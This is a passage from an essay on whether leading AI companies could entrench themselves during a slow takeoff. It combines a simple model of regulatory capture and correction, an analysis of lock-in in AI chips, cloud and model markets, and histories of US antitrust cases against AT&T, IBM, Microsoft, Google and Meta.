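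Pluralists can argue that it does, because ignorance makes regulators easier to capture and slower innovation gives regulators time to learn, while courts and elections keep to roughly the same calendar. That would lower k but not m, so L would end at 20%. People who fear entrenchment reply that lobbying also keeps to the calendar, and that legislators rarely act without an emergency. That would lower m but not k, so L would end at 80%. Both effects could be real, in which case the outcome depends on their relative size.

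The length of takeoff also matters separately from the rates, because the outcome depends on how independent oversight is when AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If the pace of AI affects neither rate, so that the capture rate k stays at 0.5 and the correction rate m at 0.2, L reaches 14% after a four-year takeoff, 30% after eight years and 55% after sixteen. If the two rates are swapped, so that correction is faster than capture, L drops below 1% in eight years. Whether a longer takeoff helps the incumbents therefore depends on which rate is larger when takeoff begins.

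### When capture weakens the correction itself

The basic equation probably overstates how well institutions can correct themselves, because it lets them undo the same fraction of dependence however much of the system incumbents already influence. In practice captured officials may enforce a law weakly, or fill it with exemptions, so that the protection shrinks while the statute stays in force. One way to represent this is to make correction weaken as L rises, by replacing mL with mL(1 − L). The equation then becomes

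dL/dt = (k − m)L(1 − L)

With the original rates, the 60% ceiling disappears. L passes 60% after about eleven years and 90% after about seventeen, and keeps approaching 100%.

This harsher version comes closer to entrenchment in the strict sense, in which the means of removing a leader have weakened. Suppose reformers eventually raise m to 0.6, just above the capture rate. L then falls from 60% to 30% in a little over two years in the basic version, but takes about 29 years to fall from 95% to 50% in the harsher one. The reform works in both, but in the harsher version it would be far too slow to rely on during a takeoff.

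Published models of related problems also depend on such choices. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a balance between human verification and a steady pressure to drift. Alignment settles at T/(T + D), where T is verification effort and D is drift pressure, so halving both changes nothing in the long run, as in the capture model. But drift in the paper's model doesn't reinforce itself. No amount of verification achieves full alignment, whereas in the capture model enough correction drives dependence to zero. If verification stops, alignment decays exponentially towards zero.

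Starting points matter more in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a model of people who hand tasks over to AI. It has two basins of attraction, so people who begin on different sides of the boundary between them drift towards different outcomes. If regulators behave similarly, two agencies under the same pressure could end up far apart because one began with better staff. The capture model has no such boundary, so when k exceeds m, an agency that starts at 1% dependence ends up at the same level as one that starts at 50%.

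*The enrichment paradox* (2026) makes the strongest claim that the loss of human skill could be permanent. In its model, people gain skill only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they delegate more as AI outperforms them. When skill nears zero, there is almost nothing left to build on, and the paper concludes that even removing the AI would not restore it. However, a small constant in the learning term of its equation allows skill to grow back very slowly once people stop delegating. Recovery might therefore take decades rather than be impossible, though that difference may not matter to a regulator in the middle of a takeoff.

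Models like these are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. For instance, they show that a general slowdown need not change the final outcome, and that it matters greatly whether capture damages the means of correction. They cannot show that capture outpaces correction in the real world, partly because their constant rates leave out scandals, elections and court rulings, any of which could raise m sharply for a year or two. Using a single L also treats all incumbents as one bloc. If one lab spends heavily to pass a licensing rule and a rival spends as much to defeat it, oversight may stay independent of both, making a takeover by either harder than the equation implies.

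Finding real values for k and m would require several years of records, such as how many of a regulator's tests run on software from the companies it regulates and how often the regulator replaces that software with its own.

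## Does the AI market lock in its leaders?

The entrenchment argument rests on the assumption that a modest lead in AI brings a developer money and makes others dependent on it. If customers can switch easily and newcomers can enter, a lab that falls behind will lose the income it needs to influence anyone. A market locks in its leaders when customers stay with them, or newcomers stay out, even after the leaders stop offering the best value.

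A company can dominate one part of the AI business and struggle in another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) classifies relationships among AI companies and separates layers such as capital, hardware, infrastructure, data and models. Lock-in among chipmakers would not by itself mean lock-in among model developers.

### High fixed costs and low running costs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the basic economics of AI models. A lab pays once to train a general model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each use, and little for each answer. A large lab can spread the training cost over more customers, so it can charge less than a small one and still make more profit. It can also spread the cost across industries, because the same model can write code, summarize contracts and plan holidays.

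Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. The company spent $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, on serving its models to customers, and $9.7 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar, on computing for research (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A rival with the same research budget and half the revenue would have spent $1.19 on research computing for every dollar it earned. A lab with that research budget and Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue would need about $11.4 billion in revenue every half-year to cover its computing, before paying staff.

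The AI market will have room for more labs if it grows faster than labs' fixed costs, but Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it would. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. Business spending on deployed AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026, according to *2026* (2026), a report from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. If both rates held, the market would have room for more labs each year.

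Training a single model also costs less than many people assume. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, which many companies could afford.

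However, half a year of Anthropic's research computing would cover about 70 such runs. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it to find out what to train. Newcomers can avoid part of that expense by copying published methods or hiring people from the leaders, though Korinek and Vipra note that they usually have to pay a premium to do so. The leaders also have to keep spending, because a frontier model can lose its lead within months, unlike a power station, which generates electricity for decades once paid for.

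### Access to chips and cloud

Most labs rent their computing power, and they have few suppliers to choose from. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, runs only on Nvidia chips, so a lab that switches to another company's chips has to rewrite code. Amazon and Google design alternatives, but a 2024 US government study found that customers could use those chips only through the designers' own clouds, so a lab that built its models around one of them was tied to that company's cloud as well.

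Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence of lock-in in the industry. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the company took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Some of that profit reflects a shortage that new factories could relieve, but a company with close competitors would struggle to earn that much for long.

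A large market share does not always mean market power, though. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, notes that efficient firms can win share without weakening competition, and that judgments of market power often depend on how broadly one defines the market. Nvidia looks close to a monopolist in graphics chips sold to data centres, but somewhat less so if the market includes the chips Google makes for itself.

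The sums committed in cloud computing are larger still. In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), The Next Web counted the future spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Very few newcomers could build a cloud on that scale, but the effect on model makers is less clear. A data centre is expensive to build and relatively cheap to run, so an owner with idle machines gains by renting them to almost anyone. If demand disappoints, this spending could make it cheaper to start a lab, even though it keeps newcomers out of cloud computing.

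### Investors who are also suppliers

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, used confidential documents to examine three deals between cloud companies and AI labs. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion).

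In each deal, the cloud company invested in the lab, and the lab promised to spend much of the money on its cloud. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. The investors also received equity or a share of profits, and in some cases exclusive rights, advance notice of important decisions, and access to the lab's technology and finances. One cloud company reasoned internally that it risked little, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

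FTC staff worried that a cloud company might give its partner priority over other labs when chips are scarce, or learn enough to compete with the partner. One investor described its deal as a "bridge" to use until its own model was good enough. Switching clouds is also slow. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so. The FTC report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) judged the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

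Anthropic's later dealings suggest that these ties constrain it less than FTC staff feared. Kahn lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and two smaller firms among its suppliers, and a lab with six suppliers can use the competition among them to get better terms. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at about 14%, with a contractual cap of 15%, and Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, the shares held mainly by its business partners carry no votes, so investors influence the company mostly through what they sell it. Korinek and Vipra add that such ties can benefit customers, because an integrated company avoids adding one supplier's profit margin to another's.

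The commitments also give the lab a reason to lock in its own customers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing and owes much of that regardless of its sales, while many of its customers can cancel with little or no notice. It has responded by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, or roughly four months of revenue at the rate of the first half of the year.

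### Learning from use

Search engines improved by recording which results people clicked, and the better results attracted more users, who produced more clicks. AI has a similar loop, but Korinek and Vipra think it is weaker. A ChatGPT user gains little directly when others join, and data from users is not the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can even benefit if each additional batch of data adds much less than the one before.

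The data "flywheel" could still decide the outcome if it became strong enough. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with flywheels of varying strength and looks for the conditions under which a single winner replaces several competing firms. Nobody has shown whether the real market meets those conditions.

Korinek and Vipra worry more about a runaway loop in which a lab's own models help it build better ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that this loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A loop strong enough to put one lab beyond its rivals' reach would probably also end the slow takeoff, so its effect should be limited while takeoff remains slow. Several labs are also running the loop at the same time.

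### What it costs a customer to leave

Swapping one chatbot for another is easy, but firms now build AI agents into their own systems, and those are harder to move. Suppose an insurer's agents handle a million claims a year and use ten million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese business newspaper's summary of Menlo's report, gives average prices per million tokens of about $0.70 for closed models and $0.13 for open-weight ones. At those prices the insurer would pay $7 million a year for a closed model or $1.3 million for an open one, which is 81% less.

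The remaining figures are invented. To switch to the cheaper model, the insurer must rewrite the agents' instructions, reconnect them to its records, test them on old claims and run both systems side by side for a while. This is a one-time cost of $3 million. If the cheaper model mishandles an extra 2% of claims and each mistake costs $200 to fix, the insurer also loses $4 million a year.

Let P be the current annual bill, S the one-off cost of moving, E the annual cost of extra errors, and T the number of years the insurer expects to stay with the new supplier. Moving saves money if the rival's discount d satisfies

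d > (S/T + E) / P

| Case | S | E | Discount needed if it stays 1 year | Discount needed if it stays 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chatbot, equal quality | $0.2m | 0 | 3% | 1% |
| Built-in agents, equal quality | $3m | 0 | 43% | 21% |
| Built-in agents, rival makes more errors | $3m | $4m | 100% | 79% |

In the last case, the rival would have to be free for the insurer to gain from switching for only a year. At the actual discount of 81%, switching pays off after about 21 months. If the two models were equally good, it would pay off after a little over six months.

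Only the one-off cost S counts as lock-in, because a customer that pays extra for fewer mistakes gets better work in return. In the second case, the current supplier can keep the customer for the year while charging $7 million for work that an equally good rival would do for just over $4 million.

The pace of AI progress affects lock-in in two opposite ways. When labs overtake one another every few months, a customer may expect to switch again soon, so it needs a larger discount to switch now. Slower progress lets a customer benefit from a switch for longer, but it also gives firms more years to build agents into their systems, which raises the switching cost S. Coding agents may lower S by doing some of the rewriting that switching requires.

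Many firms seem to avoid lock-in by paying more than one lab. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracks American businesses that use the payments company Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. Since the two labs' shares add up to 85.4%, at least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of those that bought AI, must have paid both. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concluded from Ramp's summer data that companies switch models easily as performance, prices and data requirements change.

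Switching costs are more likely to build up in the software that directs AI agents than in the models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey of businesses. Of the 162 that named a main platform for their agents, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's, although Anthropic sells businesses far more model access than either of the others. The sample is small, but it suggests that the lab with the best-selling model does not necessarily own the software that customers would find hardest to replace.

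### Bundling

A company that already sells a customer an operating system, office software or cloud services can add AI to the package. The customer then sees no separate price, needs no new contract and has little reason to try a rival's product, even a better one. Google and Microsoft have both put AI into their office software. The three large cloud companies also sell other labs' models alongside their own, so they can see which ones are popular.

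Bundling has had mixed results so far. Google has a cloud business, an office suite and the dominant search engine, yet its share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, Menlo Ventures estimates. In programming tools, where quality is easy to judge, companies founded around AI receive 96% of spending. But established software vendors hold 91% of the AI market in IT and 68% in human resources, and both shares are rising. Their software already stores customers' records and handles their daily work, so these vendors gain from bundling even when another company makes the model.

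### Concentrated chips, contested models

The leading AI developers together are taking a growing share of business spending on models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of business spending on deployed AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures. In direct sales of model access, Anthropic had 55% and OpenAI 31%. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers. It is an investor in Anthropic and profits when people believe the leaders will keep winning, but Ramp's payment data also show Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead.

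Individual companies' positions have been much less secure. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together held 69% of the market, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. Only one model was at the frontier then. A year later, 14 companies had surpassed it, and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. SpaceXAI now owns Grok, and 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid the company in October 2026, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Newcomers with a great deal of money and their own computing power can still enter the market.

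Falling prices are also a sign of rivalry. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid fell 21% in one month. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026) that Ember scored 36 on its index. Meta's larger Muse Wonder scored 44 but cost about fifty times as much per task. The best models score much higher (Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65), so cheap models put pressure on prices for routine work long before they compete with the best models.

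Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by about three months, yet open models receive only 4% of spending on models. This is mostly because they are cheaper. Open models handle 19% of the tokens that American businesses use, up from 11% a year before, but they cost $0.13 per million tokens against $0.70 for closed models, so their share of the money works out at 4.2%. The low share of spending is therefore little evidence that customers find open models hard to adopt. 岳 adds that Chinese firms receive 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, so the check that open models place on American labs depends heavily on Chinese companies continuing to release their work.

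High margins that last after good substitutes arrive would be one of the strongest signs of lock-in. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the labs were charging barely enough to cover their running costs. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times what it spent on serving its models. This suggests that the leading labs have gained some power over prices, but they still spend most of the proceeds on staying ahead. Their customers can also switch when a lab falls behind, while Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives.

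### Remedies and what they cost

Interoperability means that products from different suppliers work together through common standards. If every lab accepted requests in the same format, the insurer in the example might cut its one-off cost from $3 million to $1 million, and a rival would need a discount of 14% instead of 43%. Some of this already exists commercially through services such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models in one place. But a shared format would not remove the work of retesting agents on a model that behaves differently, and a compulsory standard can delay features it does not yet cover.

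Data portability lets a customer take its records, agent instructions and logs to another supplier. The logs may contain medical or financial details, so each transfer risks a leak. A stronger version would force leading labs to share training data with competitors, which would help newcomers more but clash with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators could instead require large companies to keep some data in silos, so that a cloud company could not use its customers' data to train its own models. This would protect rivals without spreading personal data, but a regulator would have to check how the company uses data internally.

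Governments can also pay for computing power and offer it to universities and small firms. Korinek and Vipra mention one such US programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, as a way to keep researchers in universities. Matching a frontier lab would cost far more. Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026) that Europe plans seven very large AI computing centres for about €30 billion. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic's spending on research computing alone would use up that sum in less than two years. Public computing can still be used to train smaller models and test other companies' products, which costs much less than competing at the frontier. But as long as the machines contain Nvidia chips, part of these subsidies will go to Nvidia, the most entrenched company in the industry.

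## How have dominant technology firms kept or lost their position?

The histories of AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta cover more than a century, so they can show how long leads have lasted, which market figures from a single year can't. The US government sued all five and at some point sought to break up each of them, but succeeded only with AT&T.

### AT&T, 1913–1984

AT&T's original telephone patents expired in the 1890s, and within fifteen years independent companies operated about half of American telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In December 1913, with an antitrust suit under way, it agreed to a settlement known as the Kingsbury Commitment. It promised to give up its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to connect independents to its long-distance network, and to stop buying competitors without federal approval.

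The settlement left AT&T with the only national network. Congress relaxed the limit on mergers in 1921, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw the company's interstate business. Regulation replaced competition as the main check on AT&T, but it also kept competitors out. The terms of service that AT&T filed with regulators had legal force and forbade customers to attach anyone else's equipment to a telephone.

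The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto a telephone mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948 about AT&T's ban on outside devices, and the FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1956, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T read the ruling narrowly and fought the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network, until the FCC struck down the ban in 1968. AT&T then insisted on placing its own protective equipment between its lines and other companies' devices. Customers gained a practical right to plug in any approved telephone only in the late 1970s, nearly thirty years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

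The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, accusing it of shutting out rivals in equipment and long-distance service. AT&T settled in January 1982, and on January 1, 1984 it spun off its local telephone companies as seven regional firms, seventy years after the Kingsbury Commitment, its 1913 antitrust settlement with the government. In 2005 one of the seven, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

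### IBM, 1969–1993

IBM had roughly 70% of the market for general-purpose computers when the Justice Department sued it in January 1969. It sold machines, software and support as one package, and customers who had written programs for IBM computers would have had to rewrite them to switch to another manufacturer. Five months after the suit, IBM announced that it would charge separately for software and services. This "unbundling" gave independent software companies a market. Historians disagree about how much the suit influenced the decision, since IBM had already been considering the change.

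The IBM antitrust trial opened in 1975 and was still going in January 1982, when the Justice Department dropped the case as without merit. The department announced its antitrust settlement with AT&T on the same day.

IBM lost its dominance in personal computers, a market that did not exist when the antitrust suit against it began. It released its first personal computer in August 1981. To get it on sale quickly, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which remained free to license its system to others. Rivals soon sold compatible machines, and most of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. It kept its lead in mainframes, the large central computers that banks and governments still use, but they had become a much smaller part of computing.

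### Microsoft, 1998–2017

By 1998 Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people had it, and people bought it because most programs ran on it. The Netscape web browser threatened this loop because programs that ran inside a browser might one day work on any operating system. In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, accusing it of using contracts and its own free browser to crush Netscape.

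The trial judge ordered a break-up of Microsoft in June 2000. A year later an appeals court upheld the central finding against the company but threw out the break-up order, and the two sides settled in November 2001. The settlement stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software, but Netscape never recovered. Most of the settlement expired in 2011.

Windows still leads on desktop computers, but people now do much of their computing on phones and use search engines to find information. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by March 2017 more internet use came from Google's Android than from Windows, according to the web analytics firm StatCounter. Bill Gates has said that the antitrust lawsuit distracted Microsoft from building a successful phone system. As a founder, he has a reason to blame the lawsuit, but if he is right, it weakened Microsoft more than the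 settlement did. Microsoft later grew again through cloud computing and became OpenAI's largest early backer.

### Google search, from 2020

Google entered a crowded search market in the late 1990s and won it with better results. Vaheesan (2026) agrees in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, although he works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government's cases against Google. Google then paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. It paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

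Google paid companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. These deals covered about half of all US searches, bringing Google more data and the advertising revenue to pay for the next round of deals. The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the deals were exclusive in practice and illegally protected its monopoly.

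In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he found "ample evidence" that lawful conduct, such as the quality of Google's results, had also helped it keep the monopoly, and he expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky". He banned exclusive contracts, but Google may still pay to be the default under deals of up to a year. The six-year judgment also requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results for a time.

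Mehta (2025) wrote in *United States v. Google LLC* that generative AI "changed the course of this case", because tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. He took this as a sign that competition might return, but he also extended the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini app to keep the company from carrying its dominance into AI.

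The final judgment came in December 2025, and both sides appealed. In May 2026 Judge Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing order because sharing was "still months away", according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause. In July, government lawyers asked the appeals court to consider banning all payments for default placement, according to the case record in Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC*. Both sides wanted the court to hear arguments as early as December 9, more than six years after the suit began.

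A separate case over Google's advertising tools had a similar outcome at trial. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had broken the law, but in September 2026 she declined to break up the business. MLex's *US DOJ's Woodward says Google adtech remedy order is success* (2026) quotes a senior Justice Department official proud of the result. Law360 counted it as the third failed attempt to break up a major technology company.

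European regulators tried setting rules in advance instead of bringing a lawsuit. In December 2020, the European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest platforms. In July 2026, it used the act to order Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI companies, as ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reported. In September, Google asked an EU court to suspend the orders. The process from proposal to orders took about five and a half years, slightly longer than the American case took to reach a final judgment.

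### Meta, from 2012

People join a social network because their friends are already on it, which protected Facebook from newcomers with better features. Facebook, now Meta, also bought two companies that might have become serious rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC let both deals go ahead, but in December 2020 it sued to undo them, alleging that Meta had followed a "buy or bury" strategy.

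Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case on November 18, 2025. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the FTC had sued under a provision aimed at present or imminent violations, so it had to show that Meta was a monopolist in 2025, regardless of whether it had been one in 2012. Boasberg found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube, and Meta's share of that wider market appears to be under 33%. When TikTok went offline for half a day in January 2025, its American users moved to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

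The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026. Meta replied in August that posts from friends make up less than 15% of what people see on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

People who trust markets can point out that TikTok forced Meta to rebuild its products around short videos, without any help from the courts. Critics can answer that the government cleared Meta's acquisitions, waited eight years to challenge them and needed five more to get a ruling, by which time the market it described had disappeared. Both sides are right about the facts, but the ruling doesn't settle whether Instagram would have become a strong competitor on its own.

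### How the lawsuits compare with the length of a takeoff

| Firm | Suit begins | Outcome | Years | What the suit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1984 | 9 | Break-up |
| IBM | January 1969 | January 1982 | 13 | No ruling; the government dropped it |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2001 | 3.5 | Settlement limiting its conduct |
| Google search | October 2020 | December 2025 | 5 | Limits on contracts and data sharing, under appeal |
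| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 5 | Government lost, under appeal |

If the government sued a leading AI developer on the first day of a five-year takeoff, it would have time for a settlement like the one with Microsoft or a loss like the one to Meta. A judgment like the one against Google would arrive as the takeoff ended, with appeals still to come. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for a break-up as slow as AT&T's, with about a year to spare. A twenty-year takeoff would be long enough for any of these cases and perhaps for a second attempt.

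Governments rarely sue right away, though. The ruling on Meta's purchase of Instagram came thirteen and a half years after the deal. Counting from the deal, only the twenty-year takeoff is comfortably long enough for such a case to finish.

Lawsuits can also change a company's behavior before they end. IBM unbundled its software within months of being sued, and a company under investigation may hesitate to buy a rival or threaten a customer. The table therefore understates the effect that the threat of a suit can have in a short takeoff.

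Markets were also slow to displace dominant firms. IBM's worst loss came twelve years after it launched the personal computer, and Android overtook Windows ten years after the iPhone appeared. Faster technological progress should speed up displacement by rivals, since better products would arrive sooner, but courts would still have to schedule hearings, give each side time to respond and allow appeals. In the simple model of capture and correction, the rate of correction through lawsuits would stay almost fixed, while the rate through rivals might rise. If so, correction in a faster takeoff would depend more heavily on a rival being in a position to win.

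### What the famous cases leave out

The five firms are a poor sample, since all of them became powerful enough to attract a landmark lawsuit. Nokia, BlackBerry and MySpace also led their markets but lost them within a few years, and leaving out firms like these makes dominance look more durable than it is. Leaving out companies that dominate a specialized market for decades without making the news has the opposite effect.

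Golder and Tellis (1993) found in *Pioneer Advantage* that almost half of the pioneers, the first companies in their markets, had failed across 50 product categories. They used old publications, so their data included companies that no longer existed. Earlier studies had suggested that pioneers tend to keep a large share of their markets, but those studies relied largely on surveys of surviving businesses, which can make pioneers look more successful than they were.

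Golder (2000) later compared the leading brands of 1923 with those of 1997 in 100 categories and found that only 23 of the original leaders were still in first place. If the rate was steady, about 2% of leaders lost their place each year, which would mean roughly 10% over a five-year takeoff, 18% over ten years and a third over twenty. Most of these brands sold ordinary consumer goods, and technology leaders probably fall faster, so the figures are more useful as a warning against expecting quick turnover than as a forecast for AI.

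In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) found that across American industries, the chance of top firms losing their rank rose for several decades after 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000. Leaders that invested heavily in their own software were especially likely to stay on top. This is only an association, but it suggests that software has helped leaders keep their position. If AI works like the large in-house systems in the study, it would strengthen existing leaders. Coding agents could have the opposite effect by letting small firms build such systems cheaply.

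### Do new platforms displace leaders?

The best-known theory of how leading firms lose their position comes from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) by Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor. His main example was the disk drive industry. Around 1980, new companies began selling eight-inch drives that stored 10 to 40 megabytes, when mainframe makers wanted 300 or more. Established drive makers listened to their best customers and mostly stayed with larger drives. The new companies sold to makers of smaller computers, who cared more about a drive's physical size than its capacity. The small drives then improved until they were good enough for mainframes too, and the established firms had started making them too late. Christensen called this disruption and argued that sensible managers can lose their market by serving their current customers well.

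Critics doubt that the pattern is common. The historian Jill Lepore argued in *The Disruption Machine* (The New Yorker, 2014) that Christensen had picked cases that fit his theory, and that several companies he described as losing did well afterwards. Christensen predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples, and only 9% matched all four elements of the theory.

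There is stronger evidence that established firms sometimes delay innovation to protect their existing products than that they do so often. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) found that established disk drive makers had lower innovation costs than newcomers and strong reasons to move first. They still hesitated because a new drive would take sales from their old one, which explained at least 57% of the innovation gap between them and the newcomers.

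Dominant firms survived some of the platform changes in the five histories but not others. IBM lost control of the personal computer, and Microsoft failed on phones. But Microsoft succeeded in cloud computing, and Google and Meta stayed dominant through the move to phones. Google had bought Android in 2005 and paid Apple for access to iPhone users, while Meta bought Instagram. Leaders seem to survive a platform change when they can buy the newcomer or control how it reaches customers.

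Displacing a dominant firm doesn't necessarily spread power out, either. When IBM lost control of personal computing, Microsoft and Intel gained it, and the move to phones favoured Apple and Google. A new platform can replace one dominant firm with another, which then has years to entrench itself.

### Did displacement need legal restraint first?

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey gives antitrust much of the credit for America's success in computing. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that the unbundling of IBM and the break-up of AT&T opened markets to new companies, which went on to build the software and internet industries. He contrasts this with the Soviet Union, where planners ran computing from the top, and with Japan and Western Europe, where close coordination between firms or with the state worked well for improving existing products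 but poorly for inventing new ones.

Frey worries that incumbents use politics to avoid this kind of competition. In the United States, they lobby for longer patents and for licensing rules that newcomers struggle to meet, and they use noncompete agreements to keep staff. In China, he argues, credit and contracts go to politically connected firms, although less connected ones, such as the AI company DeepSeek, tend to be more inventive.

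Frey also doubted that larger models alone would produce breakthroughs, noting that language models scored only about 5% on a reasoning benchmark called ARC. Later results have undercut this argument. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the benchmark's second version. Frey's historical argument doesn't depend on this point.

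The AT&T case best supports the idea that displacing a dominant firm requires legal restraint. Rival telephone companies could not reach customers without AT&T's lines, and they gained equal access only through the FCC and then AT&T's break-up. In 1956 AT&T had settled an earlier antitrust suit by licensing its existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to a lasting rise in innovation by other companies, but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still keep competitors from reaching customers.

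The effect of antitrust action on IBM and Microsoft is harder to judge. IBM's unbundling helped software companies, but IBM lost the personal computer market mostly through its own choices about suppliers. Microsoft's settlement may have stopped it from pressuring computer makers to block Google, but this can't be tested. TikTok took users' time from Meta without any legal restraint on Meta, and while the US government was trying to ban TikTok. Google beat AltaVista and Facebook beat MySpace without help from the courts.

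The cases better fit the narrower rule that legal restraint matters most when newcomers have to pass through something the leader controls, such as AT&T's lines or Google's default settings. Where newcomers can reach customers directly, competition has often been enough. A remedy that comes too late or misses the bottleneck may achieve little. Several states told the appeals court that without a ban on payments, Google could keep buying defaults with "the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google denies that the defaults explain its success. Mulholland (2026), writing for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, says people use Google because they want to.

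### Is AI a platform shift if the old leaders fund it?

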